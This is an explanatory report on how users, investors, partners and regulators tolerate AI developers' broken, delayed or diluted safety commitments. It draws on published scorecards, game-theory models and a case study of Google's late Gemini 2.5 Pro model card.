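# How users, regulators and partners tolerate AI developers' safety shortfalls

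## Safety commitments, the people who rely on them, and how a shortfall is punished or excused

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make public promises about what they will or won't do to keep their AI systems safe. They may promise, for example, to test a new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the tests go badly. These promises are called *safety commitments*. Most have no legal force, and developers have missed, weakened or broken many of them. A *safety shortfall* is the gap between what a developer promised, or what the law required of it, and what it did.

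No developer can operate without other people's cooperation. Users and business customers pay it, investors fund it, partner companies supply it or resell its models, and regulators permit it to operate. Any of these *stakeholders* can respond to a shortfall by leaving, suing, fining the developer or cancelling a contract. A response that costs the developer money is a *sanction*. Usually, stakeholders carry on as before. They show *tolerance* when they continue to give the developer their custom, money or permission after a shortfall they knew about or could have known about. The term is neutral, because tolerance can come from inattention or from good judgment.

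### What developers promise

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the Biden administration. The sixth is to publish a report, which developers call a model card or system card, with every significant new model. The report must cover the safety tests the company ran, the model's limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. The commitment applies only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and it is unclear whether "current" means 2023 or the day of release. A company that publishes no report can therefore argue that the commitment did not cover its model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on these commitments, recommended clearer definitions and public verification in future.

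In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments secured further commitments from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a *safety framework*, which sets out how it will test its strongest models and what it will do if they reach dangerous abilities. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a signatory must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. But signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", so long as they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them.

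The frameworks resemble one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Each one it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and committed the developer to test for them. As a model nears a threshold, the developer is supposed to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and add safeguards against misuse.

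No outside body enforces the frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examined the White House and Seoul commitments along with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In each case the company writes the rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise everything on its own authority. Rost also credits these companies with more safety work than any law had required. A fair reading of their record takes this into account, because counting only broken promises would favor developers that made none.

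### Four kinds of shortfall

Suppose a company promises to publish a model card on the day it releases any major model, and to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. If it never publishes the card, that is a *breach*. If it publishes the card six weeks late, that is a *delay*. If it first changes the promise from "on the day" to "within a reasonable time" and then publishes the card six weeks after release, it has kept the revised promise, and the shortfall is a *dilution*. If users persuade the model to help with biological weapons, that is a *failed safeguard*.

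In practice, it can be unclear whether a developer has broken a commitment. Around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access by late April 2024. Nobody had the authority to decide whether this was a breach, as a critic could argue, or a delay, as a company could.

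Dilution is even harder to establish. Rost reports that outside observers thought several of Anthropic's commitments had become weaker when it revised its framework in May 2025. But the Seoul text allows revision, and a company may well have learned something since it wrote the earlier version. A developer can also keep every promise and still have a safeguard fail. How much blame it deserves then depends on how hard it tried and how predictable the failure was.

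### What stakeholders can see, and what they can do

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse (*exit*) and staying and complaining (*voice*). Both require information, which some stakeholders have much more of than others.

An individual user can tell that a chatbot gave a bad answer but not that the company skipped a test, unless a journalist or a specialist reveals it. A dissatisfied user may be able to leave simply by cancelling a subscription. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an arrangement in which customers hold a developer to account by refusing to deal with it, and calls it "extremely forgiving". People who never use the product can't hold the developer to account this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on such people, including those whose likeness appears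 in sexual images made without their consent. Developers have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Business customers can run their own tests and write safety terms into contracts, so their complaints have more influence. Leaving is harder for them because they have built software and working habits around one developer's models. Partner companies, such as cloud providers, may learn of problems early through their engineers and can stop supplying the developer, but many of them profit from its growth.

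Investors can respond to a shortfall by selling their shares, voting or questioning management, but the risk disclosures they read beforehand can be very general. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and of corporate disclosures, reproduces a passage from an August 2018 Microsoft filing, which warned that AI algorithms may be flawed and that the company's reputation might suffer. The passage names no particular AI system, so shareholders could not tell from it where a failure might occur.

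Regulators can complain about a shortfall, but they can issue orders, fines or bans only where a law gives them the power. The UK institute cannot block a release or compel a developer to grant access, Rost notes, and no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. California's SB 53 requires incident reports for frontier models but gives no power over their release. In many countries, officials may not hear of incidents at all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (seven at most) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

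### Why misconduct goes unpunished

Even a stakeholder who could see a shortfall may do nothing about it. In a 2014 article, *Why Stakeholders Ignore Firm Misconduct*, the management scholar Michael Barnett disputed the punishment half of a popular business-school argument, that good conduct pays because customers and investors reward decent firms and punish bad ones. Barnett argued that before people punish a firm, they must notice the act, judge it to be misconduct, and then decide to punish it. Attention is scarce and can fail at each step. In *My publications*, an annotated list, Barnett says more bluntly that stakeholders have the jobs of accountant, policeman, juror and judge over companies, and "we stink at it".

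*Corporate social irresponsibility and consumer punishment* (Valor, Antonetti and Zasuwa, 2022) reviewed 131 papers on how people respond when companies behave badly. In surveys and interviews, most consumers were unaware of the incidents. Experiments, which make up 54% of the studies, hide this lack of awareness because the experimenter tells every participant about the incident.

Research on data breaches by Jung-Hoon Han, Timothy Pollock and Srikanth Paruchuri, summarised in the Strategic Management Society's *A firm's celebrity or reputation can guide how it responds*, indicates that publicly known misconduct becomes a scandal only if the press keeps covering it after the first disclosure. *No End in Sight?*, a review of research on greenwashing (misleading claims of environmental virtue), cites a finding that when firms announced stock options for their chief executives, investors paid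 more attention to how the announcement was framed than to whether the firm ever granted the options. People reading an AI developer's safety framework are in a similar position, since they too may pay more attention to how a commitment is framed than to whether the developer keeps it.

Some consumers excuse corporate misconduct when they judge it. Valor and colleagues report that some doubt the accusers, while others see the act as necessary for economic growth or as acceptable where regulation is loose. People attached to a brand discount bad news about it unless the news is extreme. Surdu and Nardella (2021), in *What are the outcomes of corporate social irresponsibility (CSI)?*, cite studies in which well-regarded firms got the benefit of the doubt, and others in which they suffered more because they had disappointed the expectations they raised. If the second pattern holds in AI, a developer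 that advertises its caution will be punished more for a lapse than a rival that never claimed to be cautious.

Only a minority of consumers go on to punish the company. Many practise what psychologists call moral decoupling: they agree that the company behaved badly but buy its product anyway because it is good. The clothing chain Primark's sales rose 20% in July 2013, three months after a factory collapse in its supply chain in Bangladesh killed around 1,129 workers. Surdu and Nardella, who give this example, suggest that a company with a distinctive product, such as Apple, has extra protection. Investors can be just as forgiving. DuPont's shares rose when it agreed in 2017 to pay $671 million over toxic spills, because Wall Street had expected a larger bill. Complaining online takes little effort, which may be why it achieves little. In *Does social media facilitate corporate misconduct?*,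 Husted draws on work with Barnett and Irene Henriques to argue that many supporters of a cause do no more than "like" a post, which lets firms wait for the criticism to pass.

Consumers react most reliably to severe harm, especially harm to themselves or to people like them. In some studies, low or mild severity made no difference. Most of this research, though, measures attitudes and intentions, which are poor predictors of behavior. Valor and colleagues also excluded defective products and bad service, so their review is better evidence of how consumers react to a missing safety report than of how they react to a chatbot that injures its user.

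### A worked example

Barnett's three steps multiply, and so respectable odds at each can produce a tiny result. The following numbers are invented. A customer has a 30% chance of noticing a breach. A customer who notices has a 40% chance of judging it to be misconduct, and one who judges it so has a 25% chance of leaving:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.03

The chance of punishment is 3%. Out of 1,000 customers, 300 notice, 120 disapprove and 30 leave.

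Now suppose the developer has a million customers, each worth $200 in profit, so that $200 million is at stake. Breaking the promise saves it $10 million, say by releasing a model a month early. With a 3% chance of punishment, the expected cost of the breach is $6 million, so the breach is profitable, and it remains so until the chance of punishment reaches 5%.

| What changes | Notice | Judge it misconduct | Punish | Chance of punishment | Expected cost |
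|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% | $6 million |
| The press covers the breach widely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% | $12 million |
| The developer offers a persuasive excuse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75% | $1.5 million |
| Switching becomes easier | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% | $12 million |
| Every customer notices | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% | $20 million |
| A scandal raises all three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.4% | $28.8 million |

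Doubling any one of the three probabilities doubles the expected cost, which here is enough to make a profitable breach unprofitable. But raising only one probability has a limited effect. Even if every customer knew about the breach, nine in ten would stay. A scandal that moderately raises all three probabilities does more damage than universal awareness of a breach that few people mind, which may be why punishment tends to come all at once when it comes.

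The steps also affect one another. The 300 people who noticed first were probably the ones who cared most. If press coverage brings in 300 more, and only 20% of these newcomers see misconduct, then a total of 180 people disapprove and 45 leave. The expected cost is then $9 million, which makes the breach profitable after all.

A single regulator poses a different sort of threat because it either acts or doesn't. With a 3% chance of action, a fine would have to exceed $333 million to outweigh a $10 million saving. With a 6% chance, a fine of $167 million would be enough.

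### Six explanations for tolerance

The arithmetic shows where punishment fails but not why. There are at least six possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions, so evidence can distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation is *ignorance*. Stakeholders may tolerate a shortfall because they never heard about it, in which case their behaviour should change when they do. Another explanation is *belief in the developer's excuses*, where stakeholders know about the shortfall but don't blame the developer. That belief should weaken when documents or a court contradict the excuse.

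Other stakeholders know about a shortfall and disapprove of it, but stay with the developer. One reason is *switching costs*, which are the money, time or quality a customer loses by moving to another developer. If these costs are why existing customers stay, new customers, who don't face them, are likely to choose another developer. If there is *no safer alternative* because rivals have similar records, leaving achieves nothing, so one would expect stakeholders to complain but mostly stay until a visibly safer rival appears. *Dependence* goes further than switching costs because the stakeholder cannot do without this particular developer. For example, a supplier's growth may rely on the developer's orders. Dependent stakeholders are likely to complain in private and punish the developer lightly.

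The remaining explanation is a *reasoned judgement* that the benefits outweigh the risk, which is not a failure. A hospital that saves thousands of hours a year with a model may sensibly keep using it after learning that the model card came out six weeks late. Some people hold this view about AI as a whole. *Can AI be Accountable?* discusses Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's argument that AI needs "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without first asking permission. Barnett's three steps cannot distinguish a customer who weighed the benefits and risk from one who did not care, since neither punishes the developer. The label of moral decoupling has the same problem, because it fits an evasion and a considered trade-off equally well. Better signs of a reasoned judgement are that tolerance shrinks as the risk grows and that the person can name something that would change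 their mind.

Even people who reason carefully about a shortfall weigh the risks and benefits to themselves, so if it endangers strangers, millions of sensible private decisions can add up to too little pressure on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this market failure, which is one reason to look to governments. *Mind: the gap* (Barnett, 2016) concluded that formal regulation may prove necessary where stakeholders cannot do the job. However, regulators also have to notice a shortfall, judge it and decide how to respond, and they too can depend on a developer.

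Five questions help to sort these explanations in a real case:

1. Who could see the shortfall?
2. Who judged it a breach?
3. Who acted?
4. What did it cost the developer?
5. Did the developer change?

Whether a developer was punished for a safety shortfall and whether it changed its behavior are separate questions. It can pay a fine and carry on as before, or improve after a complaint that brought no penalty.

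## Scorecards of kept and broken commitments

Few customers or investors have time to read a safety framework, let alone check whether the developer followed it. Some researchers and non-profits do the checking for them and publish scores. A good scorecard makes it much easier to notice a shortfall and judge how serious it is, although stakeholders must still decide whether to punish the developer.

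### Scoring the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that made the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

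The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. The kind of company probably matters more than the date. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and these six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average.

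A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate evidence that it had kept that part of the commitment, even if that was because it had published nothing. This rule is harsh because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score zero. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. The rule also lets a company raise its score by publishing more.

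It is sometimes reasonable for a company to stay silent about how it guards its model weights, because a detailed explanation could help thieves. Meta scored zero on all three weight-security indicators. If it had satisfied them and published the evidence, its total would have risen from 67% to 77%, level with Google. Silence about bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, is harder to excuse because a bounty attracts nobody unless the company advertises it. Half the companies still scored zero on that commitment.

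Other scores are probably too high. Companies that make no image or audio models passed the watermarking indicators automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of commitments that a diligent outsider could confirm, and the share that companies actually kept could be higher or lower.

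### Scoring the safety frameworks

A company can also score well by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much 12 companies had promised in the frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups, cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible for them. Companies scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and earned more for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

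The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is so demanding. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and some of the equivalent methods for AI may not exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the 12 frameworks on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where it would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For instance, only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for these risks. A company can't easily argue that a commitment is unrealistic when a competitor has already made it, though the competitor may not be keeping it.

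Six other companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection, had plainly breached them by not publishing a framework (the list of signatories grew after the summit). Breaches are harder to establish among the companies that did publish, because their promises are vague. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

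Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but the August version dropped this commitment. Google DeepMind's earlier version gave, as an example of a dangerous level of capability, AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasons when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

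There is a decent case for flexible frameworks, because developers are preparing for abilities that no model has yet, and a rigid rule written too early could force them to focus on the wrong danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose frameworks may suit a company that is still learning, but point out that they are of little use to anyone trying to hold it to account. California's SB 53 may make this worse. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a new reason to keep their frameworks vague.

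The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI's score was not affected by its release of Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

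### Grading conduct as well as promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, from safety benchmarks to whistleblower policies. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

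Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ for "existential safety", the category with the lowest grades, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but it also means that no developer will pause if each waits for the others.

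The overall grades do not show this retreat. Anthropic withdrew its pledge between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, but its score barely changed, from 2.64 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute changed some indicators between the editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, an average across six areas can easily hide a broken or weakened promise in one of them.

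Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long favored aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Mistral, which releases its model weights, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that do so, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

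| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
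| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on all three scorecards. The order below them depends on what the scorers count. Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the index, which gives credit for safety research and testing, but slightly below Meta on the text of its framework, where Google's wording is more hedged.

### Whether anyone acts on the scores

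No investor filing or senator's letter appears to cite any of these scores. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a good test because several groups of shareholders have challenged it over AI. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) describes investors who wanted a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance and targeting. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) describes a shareholder proposal that cites research on Google's AI search summaries, which reportedly make false claims nearly 17% of the time. In a press release from the shareholder group SHARE, investors complain that Alphabet has fallen behind companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which have made board committees responsible for AI.

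These investors care about AI risks and are willing to compare Alphabet with its peers. They base their arguments on contracts, product errors and board structure, perhaps because such problems are easier to connect to lawsuits and lost revenue than a low mark for risk identification is. Business customers might consult the scores privately when choosing a supplier, so the lack of public citations doesn't prove that nobody uses them.

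The grades also give customers little reason to switch developers. No developer scored a B or higher, and OpenAI's C is only slightly below Anthropic's C+. This fits the explanation that people tolerate shortfalls because they see no safer alternative.

Scores might still influence developers directly. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half the companies had answered it. But that response rate is weak evidence of growing influence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition. xAI has since stopped responding.

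Ranking Digital Rights, an older index that has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015, is a better precedent. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material. If AI scorecards work the same way, they will mostly help existing critics complain more effectively.

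### A model of conditional trust

Suppose users did act on what they learned, and refused to use AI unless they had good reason to trust it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of when this would make developers safer. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy others who are doing better rather than work out the best strategy for themselves.

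The model has populations of users, developers and regulators. In each encounter, one user either adopts an AI system or refuses it. One developer builds it either safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. One regulator either enforces the rules, which is also costly, or does not. The following payoffs use one set of numbers from the paper and apply when the user adopts the system. The symbol ε stands for the fraction of the benefit that a user still gets if the AI is unsafe. It is negative if unsafe AI does the user more harm than good.

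| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, and a safe developer or an enforcing regulator still bears its costs.

The regulator is better off not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Regulators that enforce copy those that don't, until none enforce. Developers then earn 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by being safe, so they cut corners. Users end up with unsafe AI if ε is positive and with no AI if it is negative. Raising the fine makes no difference because no regulator imposes it.

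More generally, safety pays for a developer when

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the fine, *x* the share of users who adopt, *z* the share of regulators who enforce, and *c* the extra cost of safety. With a fine of 1.5, a cost of 0.5 and every user adopting, more than a third of regulators must enforce.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. When users get some benefit even from unsafe AI, this can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce, developers become safe, and regulators then have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and developers neglect safety again.

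The second remedy was conditional trust, where users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator's funding depends on people using AI, so one that doesn't enforce the rules earns nothing, while one that does earns at least 3. Regulators therefore enforce, developers comply and users adopt. This works only if enforcement is cheap. If it costs 5 instead of 0.5, an enforcing regulator loses money even when every user adopts and every developer is safe.

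In this model, users respond to the regulator's reputation, not the developer's. They discipline developers only by giving regulators a reason to do so. Most commitments on the scorecards have no enforcer, so this mechanism would not apply to them.

Some of the assumptions are generous. One is that everyone knows whether a regulator does its job. Another is that regulators' income rises with the use of AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play the same game, suggests this could happen through taxes on AI sales or through governments spending more on regulation as AI spreads. The version with conditional trust also leaves out careless users, who would adopt AI whatever the regulator did.

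The mechanism is weaker but still works when some users are careless. With the payoffs above, if a share *s* of users is conditional and the rest are careless, a lazy regulator gets a payoff of 4 × (1 − *s*). When all developers are unsafe, an enforcing regulator gets 3, so enforcing is the better choice once more than a quarter of users are conditional. When all developers are safe, the threshold is an eighth. A minority of conditional users could therefore protect everyone else, although these thresholds depend entirely on invented numbers.

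Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that users in their model cannot choose between developers and that the model does not fully capture the race between companies. The model therefore cannot show what happens when customers leave one developer for a safer rival. They also have not tested the model's predictions on real users, developers or regulators.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), models users who check on developers themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. One type of user checks every time until the developer has been safe three times in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time. In one set of simulations, the fine was 0.1, while safety cost developers 0.5. Developers still became safe when checking cost little. When each check cost 0.5, an eighth of the benefit of safe AI, developers alternated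 between safe and unsafe behavior. When each check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually gave up on AI.

Bashir and colleagues also found that if everyone adopts without checking, safety lasts only when the fine exceeds the cost of being safe. Otherwise, when developers behave well, users stop checking, and developers can then profit by cutting corners. Scorecards could help by reducing a check to a few minutes' reading. In the model, however, a check always reveals whether the developer was safe, while a scorecard based on public documents can miss what a company doesn't disclose.

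## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable AI model at the time, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card with it. No known harm followed, and most users had no reason to notice the omission. The people who did notice were mainly journalists, policy researchers and campaigners.

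### Five months of partial answers

When Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google about the missing safety report for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch another reason, which TIME later recounted. She said that the release was "experimental" and that Google would offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a model card when it launched the finished product. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

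Google published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The card's seven pages mostly covered training, hardware and benchmark scores. Google listed tests for dangerous abilities but gave no results, and promised a report on them "soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before it finished testing, or that it now withheld results until a model reached all users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also quotes Google's reply that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

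Google published the missing results in a 17-page update on 28 April, 34 days after it released the model to the public. Google's safety framework sets danger thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, and a lower *alert threshold* for each as an early warning. According to the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model reached no critical level but crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. It solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges pitched at experienced professionals. Google responded with plans to test more often and speed up its protections.

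The May version also bears on Bankston's suspicion. In it, Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google's method assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing these tests without breaking its own rules. The assumption turned out to be correct, though the new model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

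Google was slowest to explain who else had tested the model. In early April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had done so. The longer card mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August, Google finally told TIME that they included three private organisations (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute received the model only after its public release.

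### Whether Google broke a promise

Under the White House commitments, Google owed a report on each significant public release beyond the industry frontier, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities as far as it could responsibly publish them. Google had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals, so it could hardly argue that the model fell short of the frontier. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak defense, because the commitment covers public releases and anyone could use the model for free.

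The commitment sets no deadline, however, so on a literal reading Google met it by publishing the report in late April. That reading defeats much of the commitment's purpose. The companies had acknowledged that users should understand the abilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report published in late April couldn't inform people during their first month with the model.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 leave more room for Google's defence. In AGORA's copy of the text, the first paragraph requires a company to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The eighth requires it to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. The text doesn't define deployment, and it sets a publication date only for companies' safety frameworks, not for reports on particular models. It also gives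 the UK institute no clear right to early access, because it refers to companies' "home governments" and Google is based in the United States.

Google opened its experimental model to everyone, which made the "experimental" label a weaker defence for not publishing a full report. The label would have been a good defence for a trial with a few hundred testers, because a company can learn a lot about a model's faults from a small trial, and a full report on a version it is about to change may be out of date within weeks. The label also changed to "Preview" between March and April, although the model was essentially the same. The benchmark scores in Google's "Preview" card came from the experimental model of 25 March, and in May Google added a footnote renaming the model it had called "Preview" as "Experimental".

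The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google published a year later, sets a more natural threshold. Google now commits to assess a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first "external deployment". It may skip this step for low-risk cases, such as a release to "a small number of trusted testers". This wording didn't bind Google in March 2025, but a release to hundreds of millions of people would plainly not qualify for the exception.

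In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the activist group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the first paragraph, by publishing the model card late and saying nothing about external testing, and the letter of the eighth, by not disclosing whether governments had taken part in testing. The second complaint is stronger because Google could have answered it in one sentence without revealing anything dangerous, but chose not to when journalists asked. Even so, the eighth paragraph has no deadline either, and Google did eventually answer. Nobody had the authority to rule on the case, which is best described, in the terms used earlier, as a delay that came close to a breach.

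### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI first used *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* to call supporters to a protest on 30 June 2025. It expected more than 100 people, which would have made the protest its largest to date. Its volunteers also emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* came out on 29 August 2025 with 60 signatures, and three more followed. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included former defence secretary Lord Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked Google to adopt a fixed definition of deployment: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed." They also asked for "a specific timeline for when safety evaluation reports will be released", and for the names of each model's outside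 testers and the dates of their tests.

These demands were modest and addressed the gaps in the Seoul text that had made the dispute so hard to settle. The timetable is the most debatable of the three. The signatories did not insist that every report appear on release day, a rule that might lead a company to rush its tests or pull its safety staff away from more urgent work. A public promise to report within, say, 30 days would have given Google's testers some time and let anyone check whether the company had kept its word.

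Google conceded nothing in its public reply. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The statement included no definition or timetable.

### OpenAI's missing reports

Google was not unusually late. OpenAI released Deep Research, an online research tool, in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Like Google, OpenAI said it had done the testing before the release. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies and had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

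In April 2025 OpenAI went further and declined to publish any safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The text of the Seoul commitments supports this excuse better than Google's, since they apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the White House commitments have a similar limit. But the result was worse for outsiders. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that had shown some risks in testing, though not enough to block its release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model's risks were serious enough to block its release.

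Customers who cared about timely safety reports had one less reason to switch from Google to OpenAI, because OpenAI's reporting was no more punctual.

### What the delay cost, and what changed

No government is known to have penalised Google over the report, and no business customer or partner publicly left because of it. Britain had no law under which it could act. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said in a 2024 government press release that the Seoul commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies. Labour's Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, went further during that year's election campaign, pledging to "require" companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the Labour government had delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach, according to press reports cited by TIME. The Trump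 administration had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

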